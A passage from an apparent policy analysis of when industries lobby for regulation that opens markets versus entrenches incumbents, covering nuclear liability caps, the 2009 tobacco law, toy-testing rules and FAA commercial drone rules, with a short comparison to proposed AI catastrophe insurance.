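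Supporters of the Act can cite its record, but decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a risk this rare. No accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced the most claims and cost about $71 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the system has earned the government modest net revenue. The Congressional Research Service, however, compares the limit with the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident, with three reactors failing at one site, would be limited to $47.8 billion.

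Critics also argue that a company that doesn't pay for the worst accidents will take less care to prevent them. People living near two planned Duke Power plants in the Carolinas sued in 1973, together with an environmental group and a labor organization. A federal district court agreed with them, holding that the Act encouraged irresponsibility and that the amount victims could recover bore no rational relation to what they might lose. The Supreme Court reversed this in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Burger wrote that the cap left the licensing process as rigorous as before, and that in an accident the utility itself would suffer perhaps the largest losses and might go bankrupt. He conceded that the $560 million cap was arbitrary but thought any figure would be, and he relied on Congress's commitment to act if damage exceeded it.

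Burger's point about bankruptcy also implies that even without a cap, a utility would have had little financial reason to worry about damage beyond its assets, because it can't lose more than it owns. The cap probably weakened incentives more for a rich supplier like General Electric, which had a lot to lose and now paid nothing to victims.

The pool gives owners a reason to care about safety at one another's plants, since each pays for an accident at any of them. It does less to discipline a careless owner, who pays the same share as everyone else, about 1 percent per reactor. The first layer is better targeted because, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers put considerable effort into pricing each site's risk, though their policy limits protect them from the largest losses.

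### Enabling or entrenching?

The nuclear industry's request looks mostly enabling on the six tests for telling the two kinds of request apart. The obstacle existed before the campaign, although it lay in the insurance market more than in a statute. The limit on the coverage insurers would offer is better evidence of that obstacle than anything the reactor companies said, because the insurers gained nothing by turning business away. In *Duke Power*, the Act's opponents had to show that the industry needed it, because they could sue only if the plants were unlikely to exist without the cap. The district court found that this was so, but it relied heavily on the companies' own testimony.

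The Act also made entry easier. Every licensed power plant got the indemnity, and the fee rose with the size of the reactor, so it didn't burden small firms more than large ones. Smaller utilities probably needed the help more than Consolidated Edison did, and a Nebraska public utility, the Consumers Public Power District, had asked for legislation as early as 1955. Only representatives of the AFL-CIO, the labor federation, opposed the bill at the 1957 hearings. The federation was then fighting the AEC over the safety of a reactor near Detroit. The Act put no new costs on coal plants, though critics say it distorts the energy market in nuclear power's favor.

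The companies' record on accepting costly duties is weaker. In 1957 they had to buy insurance that most of them wanted anyway. Over the AEC's objections, Anderson added requirements for public hearings on every power reactor and for the publication of safety reviews, and General Electric supported the reviews. The serious financial duty, paying for accidents at other owners' reactors, came in 1975. The industry did continue its support once the text was binding, and it still considers the liability limits a prerequisite for new reactors.

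By 1978 the United States had 63 privately operated plants. The Congressional Research Service calls the limits crucial to establishing the industry, but the government was also helping to pay for early reactors, so we can't credit the Act with all of them. Operators and suppliers both gained from the limits, while people living near the plants bore the risk of losses above them.

### Copying the Act for AI

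Some writers on AI want a similar system for severe accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that private companies bear the first layers of loss and the government the excess, and that the companies accept security requirements, transparency or premiums in return. This is closer to the 1957 Act than to the present one, which gives large reactors no fixed layer of federal cover. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but grants that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) is more cautious and expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind should have. A reactor accident is easier to identify because it has a location and a measurable release of radiation. The industry pool would also be hard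 to copy, because few companies train the most capable models. If five of them each contributed as much as the owner of one reactor, they would raise about $830 million, compared with the nuclear pool's $15.8 billion.

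## Tobacco and toy safety: rules backed by market leaders

Reactor builders wanted a law before they would take on the risk of an accident, but cigarettes and toys were already on sale everywhere when leading manufacturers supported new federal rules. Those rules therefore had little market left to open. Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes, backed the 2009 law that put tobacco under the FDA. Large toy makers backed mandatory safety tests after a wave of recalls in 2007, and Mattel, the largest, then got permission to run the tests in its own laboratories.

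### Why Philip Morris changed sides

In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. Philip Morris and other tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency. Drugs and medical devices have to be safe and effective, and no cigarette could meet that standard. The Court reasoned that the FDA would therefore have had to take all cigarettes off the market, which Congress had never intended.

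A few weeks before the ruling, Philip Morris announced that it was now open to some regulation. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) connects the change to the company's ruined reputation. Tobacco executives had sworn to Congress in 1994 that cigarettes weren't addictive, and in 1998 the four major companies agreed to a $206 billion settlement with 46 states. Philip Morris fell from second among Fortune's most admired corporations in 1990 to 147th in 1997.

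Philip Morris gave predictability as its reason for seeking regulation. In a 2001 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) summarizes, the company asked for a separate set of rules for cigarettes. Under its proposal, the FDA could require design changes that reduced harm, but it couldn't ban cigarettes or make them unacceptable to adult smokers. Philip Morris also wanted standards for selling potentially less harmful products, which the industry hoped to market without fear of FDA enforcement.

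Philip Morris also had less public reasons for supporting FDA regulation. According to UCSF (2005), the company's market research indicated that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. A quality standard in Akerlof's used-car market helps because it gives buyers accurate information, but FDA oversight could reassure smokers about a product that was as deadly as before. Congress tried to prevent this by barring advertising that could make consumers think the FDA endorsed a tobacco product.

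The company also wanted protection from lawsuits. In 2000 its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told congressional staff that the company would do everything it could to kill any bill that left state damage claims intact.

### Three provisions that favored the leader

Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* (2009) pointed out that President Obama presented the law at its signing as a victory over decades of tobacco lobbying, while Philip Morris's home page announced the company's support. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which together had about 38 percent of the market, opposed the bill. They said they supported FDA regulation in principle, but they probably feared this version would lock in Philip Morris's lead.

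- **Advertising.** The law ended brand sponsorship of sports and entertainment events and limited advertisements in publications with many young readers to black text on white. The FDA could go further, within the limits of the First Amendment. Smokers who see little advertising will mostly keep buying a brand they know, and Philip Morris owned the best-selling one, Marlboro.
- **New products.** A manufacturer needs FDA approval to sell a new product and has to show that selling it is appropriate for protecting public health, counting the effects on nonsmokers as well as smokers. The Congressional Research Service found it hard to imagine a conventional new product meeting this standard. The main way around it is to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.
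- **Existing products.** Anything on sale by February 15, 2007 was exempt from review, as Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, note. Marlboro could stay on the shelves, while a company with a new brand had to get past the agency first.

In *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris* (Higgins, 2009), a Reynolds spokeswoman said that if companies can't communicate with customers, existing trends will probably continue. Philip Morris replied that every manufacturer would have to meet the same high standards and none would gain an advantage. But the same standards can affect a company with 51 percent of the market very differently from one with 28 percent.

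Barker isn't sure that the advertising limits helped Philip Morris much. The 1998 settlement had already ruled out most advertising, and less advertising would probably shrink the whole market. If it shrank by 10 percent, Philip Morris would need about 57 percent of the remaining market, up from 51 percent, to sell as many cigarettes as before. Barker calls the split within the industry a mystery.

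The law also banned candy and fruit flavors in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which made up more than a quarter of the market. Many saw the exemption as a concession to win Philip Morris's support. But it is weak evidence that Philip Morris planned to hurt its competitors, because one of them, Lorillard, owned the best-selling menthol brand, Newport.

Philip Morris didn't get everything it had asked for. The law gave manufacturers no protection from lawsuits. It also left out a limit found in some earlier bills that would have stopped the FDA from making cigarettes unacceptable to adult smokers, though the agency still can't ban cigarettes or require zero nicotine.

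### Why health groups joined it

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking lobby, worked for the law with the major cancer, heart and lung associations. In Yandle's terms, these groups were the Baptists and Philip Morris was the bootlegger. Tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, yet was exempt from basic consumer protections such as ingredient disclosure and product testing. The Campaign's spokesman conceded to Higgins that the bill could strengthen Philip Morris, but said that shrinking the total market mattered more than any one company's share of it.

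Other health advocates thought the groups had conceded too much. Glantz and colleagues objected that the industry got three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee, and that the agency had to consider whether a new standard was technically achievable and whether it would create a black market. They expected years of lawsuits over such requirements. They also thought the groups had settled for too little, because the groups had negotiated the basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power and didn't reopen them after the 2008 election.

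The public did gain from the bargain. Manufacturers could no longer use most candy and fruit flavorings or the words "light" and "mild", which many smokers had taken to mean safer. States regained the power to restrict cigarette marketing, which federal law had taken from them in 1965. But in August 2026, seventeen years after the law passed, a federal appeals court kept the FDA's latest version of the large graphic warnings on hold, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

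### New products and market shares after 2009

The FDA reviewed new products very slowly at first. By January 2013 companies had claimed substantial equivalence for 3,788 products, according to *New Tobacco Products* (2013), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Companies could sell 3,165 of these while they waited, because they had applied before a deadline in March 2011. The other 623 had to stay off the market until the FDA decided. By late June 2013 it had decided six cases, allowing two products and rejecting four. The agency had spent less than half of the nearly $1.1 billion it had collected in industry fees, so money wasn't the problem.

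The FDA's pace later improved. Of more than 2,500 applications for products not yet on sale, it eventually cleared 601, found 202 not equivalent and refused to accept 288. These figures count products rather than companies, so they don't measure how many competitors the law kept out. But companies had to wait years for an answer if they wanted to change their cigarettes, and not if they kept their 2007 range.

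There is less evidence on market shares. Marlboro had 39.5 percent of the retail market in the third quarter of 2026, down one percentage point from a year before, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026). Altria is Philip Morris's parent company. The 51 percent from 2009 covered all of Philip Morris's brands, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Marlboro is still dominant, but it was dominant before the law and might have stayed dominant without it.

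Altria's position is different in nicotine pouches, where its chief executive, Sal Mancuso, calls it the underdog. In September 2026 it sued the FDA over the review system for new products. *Altria sues FDA over tobacco product review system* (Rumney and Stempel, 2026) reports that some applications had been under review for more than six years, although the law sets a limit of 180 days. Altria complained that foreign competitors who ignored the rules were taking its customers. Reynolds subsidiaries asked to join the suit, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, and in October the judge paused the case while the FDA considered revisions.

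In *Altria CEO says 'responsibility needs to be at the heart'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Mancuso says he still wants a high standard but calls the regulations "broken". His complaint makes sense for a company that now has new products to sell. A slow review protects whoever is ahead if the FDA can keep unapproved products off the shelves, but Altria is behind in pouches and the FDA can't keep unapproved ones from being sold. Health groups have moved in the opposite direction, and in July 2026 a coalition sued the FDA for letting companies sell e-cigarettes and pouches without authorization (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA*, 2026).

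### Toy testing and Mattel's laboratories

Several dozen companies recalled toys in 2007. Six of the recalls involved Mattel and covered more than 2 million toys, according to the Center for Environmental Health's *Third-Party Safety Tests Not Required by Mattel*. The main worry was lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The law required makers of children's products to have them tested by a laboratory recognized by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and to certify, based on those tests, that they met the rules on hazards such as lead paint and small parts.

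Testing cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per toy model, according to Reason's *Plastic Politics*. A $1,000 test adds one cent to the cost of each toy if a company makes 100,000 of them, and $10 if it makes 100. The law treated workshops that used wood and cotton the same as importers of plastic toys. Most small toy makers hadn't known the law was coming. One owner wrote in a comment on the Learning Resources blog (2010) that she was closing her business largely because of the law.

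Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for a provision that let companies test toys in their own "firewalled" laboratories if they could show the CPSC that the laboratories were protected from pressure by the rest of the company. Seven of Mattel's laboratories were the first to qualify. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the CPSC later approved two more, after Mattel showed that they would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory. Mattel said that in-house testing let it do more tests than any other toy company.

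Any company could apply for the same status, but it first needed its own laboratory. Michael Green, who ran the watchdog group Center for Environmental Health, said in California Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs* that Mattel would save money while competitors kept paying for outside tests.

Congress gave small makers some relief from outside testing in a law signed on August 12, 2011, according to the CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011). To qualify, a company could sell no more than $1 million of consumer products a year and make no more than 7,500 units of the product a year. These makers still had to meet the same safety limits. They also still needed outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead paint and small parts, but no longer needed them for many other requirements.

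Parents gained a routine check for a hazard they can't see, but the size of that benefit is uncertain. Mattel had no further lead recalls in the two years after 2007, but it would presumably have been more careful after the scandal anyway, and the CPSC delayed enforcement of the testing rules for a year.

### Could voluntary standards have done the job?

Several industries were asking for federal rules in September 2007, and Lambert (2007) argued in *Businesses Clamoring for More Regulation* that this should worry consumers. He considered four possible motives: a single standard instead of many, fewer lawsuits, consumer confidence, and higher costs for competitors. Companies could get a single standard and consumer confidence by setting a voluntary standard of their own, as private certifiers already do for kosher food. If they were worried about lawsuits, they could ask for an optional government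 standard with a safe harbor for companies that followed it. Because they were asking for mandates instead, Lambert concluded that raising rivals' costs was the most plausible explanation.

Lambert was writing mainly about food companies. The toy recalls were only partly a failure of voluntary standards, because lead paint on toys was already illegal, and Mattel later paid a $2.3 million penalty for violating the ban. Testing, however, had been left to manufacturers, and Mattel had been running its own laboratories for decades. The recalls are therefore good evidence against relying on companies to check themselves, but much weaker evidence about Lambert's alternative, in which an outside certifier checks the toys and the company gets legal protection in return.

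A stronger reply to Lambert is that a careful toy maker can lose sales because of somebody else's lead paint if parents stop trusting toys in general. A voluntary label would solve this only if parents learned to look for it, as buyers of kosher food do. A company could therefore want a mandate solely to protect that trust, and Lambert is too quick to infer that a company asking for one wants to hurt its competitors. The public has its own reason to prefer a mandate, since an optional standard does not protect a child whose parents buy the cheapest unlabeled toy.

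Trust doesn't explain all of Mattel's lobbying. Worried parents would presumably find an outside laboratory's approval more convincing than Mattel's own, yet Mattel spent money lobbying to avoid needing outside approval.

Lambert's argument works better for tobacco. Philip Morris could have advertised less and disclosed more without any law, although it might have lost customers to competitors who didn't. Protection from lawsuits can't have been decisive, because the company supported the final bill without it. But no voluntary standard could have stopped the FDA from acting against a product sold as less harmful, so Philip Morris did need a law for that.

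### How the two cases do on the six tests

Neither industry faced a ban on its main product. Philip Morris faced a real legal obstacle only for reduced-risk products, and the toy makers' problem was frightened customers. Both laws made market entry harder. A cheaper toy rule was possible, because Congress adopted one in 2011 that kept outside testing for the worst hazards. For tobacco, Congress could have restricted advertising and flavors without exempting every product already on the market in 2007, but reviewing the whole market at once would have overwhelmed an agency that made only six decisions in four years.

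Philip Morris's challengers opposed the tobacco bill, and small toy makers complained as soon as they understood the testing law. The new duties cost both market leaders something, but less than they cost competitors, because Philip Morris already had the best-known brand and Mattel already had the laboratories. Philip Morris stands out for supporting a binding text that lacked some of its main demands, which suggests that its support was sincere and that it expected to come out ahead anyway.

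Both requests therefore look more protective of incumbents than the nuclear industry's did, especially the tobacco request, because that law exempted existing products from a review that new ones had to pass. Calling either law a case of regulatory capture would require evidence that it moved policy away from the public interest. That is hard to argue about lead tests on toys, and the cancer, heart and lung associations plainly didn't believe it about the tobacco law.

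## Commercial drones in the United States

For years, almost no American drone company could legally fly for pay, whereas cigarette and toy companies could sell their products with or without the laws they supported. Drone companies asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for rules allowing paid flights, and in 2016 it issued one for flights within the operator's sight. Companies that wanted to fly farther asked for a second rule. The FAA proposed it in 2025, and some of the companies that had asked for it objected to the terms.

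### How paid flight became illegal

Before 2007, some businesses flew small drones under a 1981 FAA circular that gave safety advice to model airplane hobbyists. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), a two-page policy notice, ended this by barring anyone from flying an unmanned aircraft "without specific authority", which the circular did not give to businesses.

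A company could still apply for an airworthiness certificate, as it would for an airplane. But the FAA was issuing only experimental certificates for drones, and had issued five. These certificates allowed flights for purposes such as research and crew training, but not for compensation or hire.

Commercial drones faced obstacles in federal aviation law as well as in the notice. The law treats any device built or used for flight as an aircraft, including a three-pound camera drone. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) explains that an aircraft normally needs an airworthiness certificate and a certified pilot. A pilot who flies for hire needs a commercial license, which takes 250 hours of flying. Pilots must also "see and avoid" other aircraft. The FAA wrote that requirement in 1968 for pilots looking out of a cockpit, and it concluded that an operator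 on the ground couldn't comply.

It was less clear whether the FAA could enforce its policy. The agency fined a photographer, Raphael Pirker, $10,000 for flying a drone commercially near the University of Virginia. In March 2014 an administrative judge threw out the fine, ruling that no FAA regulation covered the flight, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The FAA still insisted that commercial drones were illegal, and that November the full National Transportation Safety Board disagreed with the judge and held that a drone is an aircraft under the FAA's rules.

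### Exemptions and the "regulatory void"

Congress had already tried to fix the problem in the aviation law of 2012, which ordered the FAA to write a rule for small drones and set September 30, 2015 as the deadline for integrating drones into the national airspace. As a shortcut, Section 333 of the law allowed the Secretary of Transportation to let some drones fly without an airworthiness certificate after considering their size, weight and speed, how close they would come to airports and populated areas, and whether the operator could see them.

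In April 2014, a month after the Pirker ruling, AUVSI, the drone industry's main trade association, wrote to the FAA with a model aircraft group and 31 other organizations. They complained of a "regulatory void" that left entrepreneurs idle or flying without proper safety guidelines. They asked the FAA to speed up the rule and to use Section 333 in the meantime.

The list of signatories is more informative than the complaint. Wheat growers, realtors and press photographers presumably wanted to use drones, but the signatories also included private pilots, helicopter operators and air traffic controllers, who had to share the sky with drones. AUVSI's estimate that each year of delay cost the country more than $10 billion deserves less weight, because its own forecast of $82 billion over ten years averages only $8.2 billion a year.

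The FAA granted its first Section 333 exemptions that September. A year later it had received more than 3,000 requests and granted 1,742, according to AVweb's *UAS Industry Urges FAA To Finalize Drone Rules*. When the general rule took effect in August 2016, it had granted more than 5,500. AUVSI analyzed these exemptions and found 42 types of business, with aerial photography the most common, according to General Aviation News' *Commercial drones cleared for takeoff* (2016). About 90 percent of the recipients had fewer than ten employees and less than $1 million in annual revenue. Most probably bought their drones off the shelf. An earlier AUVSI count, from when nearly 3,000 companies had exemptions, found that the Chinese company DJI made about 65 percent of the drone models named in the exemptions, Precision Farming Dealer reported.

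A company with a Section 333 exemption still needed someone on the job with a license to fly manned aircraft, because Section 333 didn't let the FAA waive pilot certification. Even the easiest license to get, the sport pilot license, required 20 hours of flight time. The FAA itself thought that much of this training had little to do with flying a drone.

On the day the 2015 deadline passed, AUVSI (2015) and 28 other organizations wrote again to ask for a general rule that would "do away with the case-by-case system of approvals". They also warned of a patchwork of state laws. California's legislature had just tried to restrict drones from flying below 350 feet over private property, and the signatories argued that only the federal government could regulate airspace. The drone industry wanted to keep states out, whereas Google had asked individual states for permission to run self-driving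 cars.

### Amazon and the line of sight

In February 2015, the FAA published a draft rule that required operators to keep their drones in sight. Wedding photographers could work within that limit, but it did not suit Amazon's plans. In *Testimony of Paul Misener* (2015), Amazon's vice president for global public policy told a House committee that the company planned to deliver packages of up to five pounds within 30 minutes, to customers ten miles away or more. He said the draft rule would not permit the service.

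Amazon's April letter to the FAA also objected to the limit of one drone per operator, according to *Amazon and the FAA can't seem to agree on drones* (Vanian, 2015). A van driver can deliver dozens of packages on one route, so a drone that carries one package at a time and needs its own full-time operator would have trouble competing.

The FAA was cautious because an operator on the ground might not see an approaching airplane or might lose the radio link to the drone. Misener replied that both were ordinary engineering problems. He wanted the FAA to set a level of safety and let companies prove they could meet it, instead of banning whole categories of flight. He also asked for federal rules that would stop states and localities from regulating any drone the FAA had authorized.

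The Small UAV Coalition, whose members included Amazon and Google, noted that five European countries already allowed flight beyond the operator's sight. Misener told Congress, however, that no country where Amazon had distribution facilities yet had rules allowing commercial drone delivery, which makes the European precedent weaker than it looks. The Small UAV Coalition (2015) supported the draft's framework but called many of its terms unduly restrictive. AUVSI also supported more flexibility and asked for night flights and flights beyond the operator's sight, according to AIN's *Drone Groups Comment on FAA's Small UAS Draft Regulation* (2015).

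Amazon and Google disagreed about timing. Google urged the FAA to finish quickly, since a long delay would leave the rule out of date. Amazon worried that a rule for easy cases, such as photography and farming, would postpone one for harder cases, such as delivery. That worry proved justified, but making photographers and farmers wait for delivery drones would have helped Amazon at most.

The FAA allowed the low-risk flights and offered waivers to companies that could show they would fly safely outside the limits. DJI suggested that inspectors routinely grant waivers to every operator who met certain standards. The FAA answered that opening the airspace to whole categories of drones would require another formal rulemaking, so operators who wanted to exceed the limits again had to apply case by case.

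### What Part 107 allowed and what it dropped

The rule, known as Part 107, took effect on August 29, 2016. It covers drones under 55 pounds. The operator has to keep the drone in sight, fly by day or in twilight, stay below 400 feet or close to a tall structure, and not exceed 100 miles an hour. The drone can't fly over bystanders and must give way to all other aircraft. One person can fly only one drone at a time.

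Within those limits, Part 107 removed most of the old requirements:

| | 2007 policy | Section 333 exemption | Part 107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | Yes, but normally not for paid work | Yes | No, except near some airports |
| Airworthiness certificate | Yes | No | No |
| Pilot | Manned-aircraft license | Manned-aircraft license | Knowledge test, security check, minimum age of 16 |

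Because of the limits on flight, the FAA had little reason to certify the drone itself, and it could test the operator on airspace and weather without requiring flying hours. A typical small private airplane weighs 1,300 to 6,000 pounds, so a drone under 55 pounds does much less damage if it falls, especially if nobody is underneath. An operator who can see the drone can usually also see an airplane coming.

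Part 107 allowed paid deliveries, but only within the operator's sight and within one state. *Final Drone Regulations* (2016), from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, puts the visual range at roughly a mile. Amazon had planned for a range of ten miles, which covers a hundred times the area.

The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations thought even this rule went too far. It objected to a lower level of safety "in the name of expedience" and wanted one system that could eventually handle unmanned aircraft as large as airliners. Airlines for America, the airlines' trade group, supported starting with low-risk flights.

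### Costs, benefits and entry

The FAA estimated that a new operator would spend $150 to get certified, less than for any other pilot certificate that allows nonrecreational flying. A flat cost like this usually favors large firms, but $150 is too little to keep out anyone who can afford a drone.

The FAA forecast a net benefit to society of between $733 million and $9.0 billion over five years. The range is wide because the agency used two forecasts of how many drones people would buy. It measured the benefit mainly as consumer surplus, the value customers get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

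American Action Forum reported a surplus of $785 million against costs of $353 million in the low case, and $9.3 billion against $2.5 billion in the high case. Deducting all the costs leaves net benefits of $432 million and $6.8 billion. The FAA's net figures are much higher because it deducted only some of the costs, reasoning that companies choose whether to get certified and so must expect to gain more than they pay. American Action Forum found it odd that the FAA gave so little space to safety benefits, since most people worry about collisions.

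Entry was rapid. By the end of 2017, the FAA had certified 73,673 remote pilots (McNabb, 2018), or about 4,600 a month since the rule took effect, compared with about 230 exemptions a month under Section 333. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because one exemption could cover a company with several pilots and some of the early certificates must have gone to people who were waiting for the rule. Drones were also getting better and cheaper, but a twentyfold difference is hard to explain without the change in the law.

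The FAA's *Active Pilots Summary* (2026) lists 523,262 remote pilots on June 1, 2026, seven times as many as at the end of 2017. That is slightly more than the table's private, commercial and airline transport pilots combined.

Flight data is a useful supplement to certificate counts, because a certificate holder may have no customers. According to DroneXL (2026), the FAA processed 688,716 drone authorizations between January and November 2025 through LAANC, its automated system for airspace around airports, and about half a million of them (72.8 percent) were for Part 107 flights. People have registered more than a million drones under Part 107, although the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) listed only 453,635 current commercial registrations in November 2025. In its 2026 forecast, the FAA suggests that new registrations may have peaked in 2024, at 11,300 a month. These figures rule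 out the idea that Part 107 excluded small operators, though they don't show what happened to prices.

### The second request

Companies had to apply for waivers to exceed Part 107's limits. AIN's *FAA Issues 76 Waivers as Part 107 Drone Rule Takes Effect* (2016) reported that the FAA granted 76 on the first day, mostly for night flights. But the FAA wouldn't waive the line-of-sight limit for companies that carried other people's goods for pay. These companies needed an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for small commercial airlines. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators that have one.

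The industry had been asking for a general rule since before Part 107 existed. Misener told Congress in 2015 that he sat on an FAA working group on flight beyond line of sight, which had met twice in 2014 and not at all since. In 2021 the FAA convened a larger committee to recommend a rule. Its members included Amazon and Wing, the drone company owned by Google's parent, and it reported in 2022. In 2024 Congress set a deadline for proposing the rule, and the FAA proposed Part 108 on August 7, 2025, almost eleven months late.

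In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects such a rule to matter most for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, where a drone may have to travel for miles. Part 108 would replace individual waivers with general permission, but on more demanding terms than Part 107. A company would need an FAA permit for a smaller, lower-risk operation or a certificate for a larger one. The manufacturer would have to declare that the aircraft met FAA-accepted technical standards. Responsibility would rest mainly with the company rather than an individual pilot.

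Companies that had wanted the rule objected to several parts of it, including the FAA's proposal to stop waiving the line-of-sight limit under Part 107. A company already flying out of sight under a waiver would have to qualify again under the new rule, possibly with different aircraft. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that AUVSI has asked for provisions to move existing waiver holders to the new rule.

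That request could help incumbents or merely spare them a shutdown, depending on its terms. A short transition lets a working business replace its equipment. A permanent exemption would hold existing operators to easier rules than newcomers, much as the tobacco law exempted cigarettes already on sale in 2007.

Companies also objected to a requirement for redundant power, which would keep a drone flying if one source failed. A backup would be useful over a city, but it adds weight, and a delivery drone has little to spare if it can carry only five pounds. A company might get the same protection from a parachute or a route over empty land. The objection is consistent with what Amazon said in 2015, before it saw a binding text, when it argued that the FAA should set a level of safety without dictating how to reach it.

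Security vetting was another complaint. Part 107 already required a check on each certified pilot, but a delivery company may have many more people supervising flights and handling aircraft, and they can't start work until their checks clear. Overall, AUVSI wants requirements proportionate to the risk of each operation. That sounds reasonable, but a trade association and a security agency will probably measure risk differently.

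### The clause that shuts out DJI

Under the proposed Part 108, a drone would qualify only if its manufacturer built it in the United States or in a country with a suitable airworthiness agreement with the United States. This would exclude DJI, whatever the quality of its drones. Photographers could still fly a DJI drone within sight under Part 107, but they couldn't use it for the longer flights that Part 108 would allow.

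One argument for the clause is safety. The FAA can't easily inspect factories abroad, and an agreement lets it rely on the other country's regulator. However, the FAA could also test the aircraft itself or demand more evidence from the manufacturer, which would burden DJI without excluding it.

American drone makers would gain most. Operators, especially small ones, would lose if they had to replace DJI drones with more expensive aircraft. Amazon and Wing have less to fear because they design their own delivery drones, but this doesn't show that they asked for the clause. Carpenter and Moss warn against inferring who caused a rule from who profited from it. The government also had its own reasons for the clause. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 on American "drone dominance", and the FAA lists expanding domestic production among the purposes of its work on drones.

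### Who has to give way

Private pilots signed both of the industry's letters, in 2014 and 2015, but they oppose an important part of the new proposal. Part 107 requires drones to give way to all other aircraft, but Part 108 would in some circumstances require a manned aircraft to give way to a drone if the aircraft isn't broadcasting its position through an ADS-B Out transmitter or a similar device. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, the airspace around busier airports, and flights over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

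The change would make drones cheaper to equip. A drone can pick up a broadcast with a simple receiver, but it needs cameras, radar or microphones to find an aircraft that isn't transmitting. If that aircraft has to give way, the drone company can spend less on detection, but the aircraft's pilot has to buy a transmitter or somehow spot a small drone in time to avoid it. The industry wanted a change like this, since the 2021 committee had recommended one.

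The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not that aircraft carries a transmitter. It also wants to keep the current right-of-way rules, which depend on how easily each type of aircraft can maneuver. Airlines and airline pilots have also raised safety objections. The pilots probably have the stronger argument, because a person in a cockpit has more to lose from a collision than a company that loses a drone.

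The FAA reopened public comments on the problem in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how manned and unmanned aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

Requiring pilots to buy equipment or give way to drones would not be a clear case of raising rivals' costs, because most private pilots don't compete with drone companies. Some professional pilots do, including helicopter crews who inspect power lines and crop dusters who spray fields, and the FAA expected drones to replace some manned inspection flights. The requirement would burden those businesses and help their competitors.

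### Where the rule stands

The FAA sent the final version of Part 108 to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026. The agency had until December 7 to issue the rule and missed that deadline too. The rule was still under review on the morning of December 8, so nobody outside the government knows which of the disputed clauses are in the final version.

AUVSI responded to the missed deadline by urging the administration to publish the rule along with Part 146, a companion rule for outside companies that provide services to drone operators. The industry clearly prefers having a rule to waiting longer. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports that industry officials regard the coming rule as a starting point for commercial scale, so they will presumably keep asking for changes.

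### Same industry, different results

| Test | Part 107 | Part 108, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle before the request | A near-total ban on paid flight | A ban on routine flight out of sight, with waivers for some companies |
| Entry | Much easier | Easier for most newcomers, harder for some waiver holders, closed to DJI |
| Small firms and challengers | Broad support | Support for a rule, but DJI loses and small operators may pay more |
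| Costly duties | Few, and cheap for everyone | Many, several of which the companies dispute |
| Support for binding text | Yes, with requests for more freedom | Yes for the rule, no for several clauses |
| Entry and prices afterwards | Over 523,000 pilots by June 2026, prices unknown | Too early to tell |

Part 107 is about as clear an enabling rule as we are likely to find. The weak result on costly duties doesn't count against it much, because a company that accepts few duties can't use them to burden its competitors. Amazon's dissatisfaction also supports this reading, since Amazon was the largest company in the debate and got little of what it wanted, while thousands of very small companies got nearly everything they wanted.

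Part 108 still responds to a request for rules that open a market, since the line-of-sight limit prevents a delivery service from operating normally. The proposal looks more mixed than Part 107 mainly because flying out of sight is harder to make safe. Part 107 relies on the operator watching the drone, which requires no extra equipment. When the operator can't see the drone, the aircraft and the company have to keep the flight safe, and the FAA needs some evidence that they can. A small operator has to spread the cost of that evidence over fewer flights.

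In 2014 almost everyone in the industry was equally shut out, so nearly any workable rule helped them all. By 2025 some companies had waivers, seven had air carrier certificates, and DJI had a large base of customers, so the same clause could help one company and hurt another.

Some of the provisions that protect incumbents also have little to do with what Amazon and Wing requested. A company that needs the government's permission can't easily refuse conditions that officials add for other purposes, such as building up domestic manufacturing. The delivery companies asked only to fly farther, but if the final rule keeps the country-of-manufacture clause, it will protect American drone makers from competition with DJI.

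## State laws on self-driving cars

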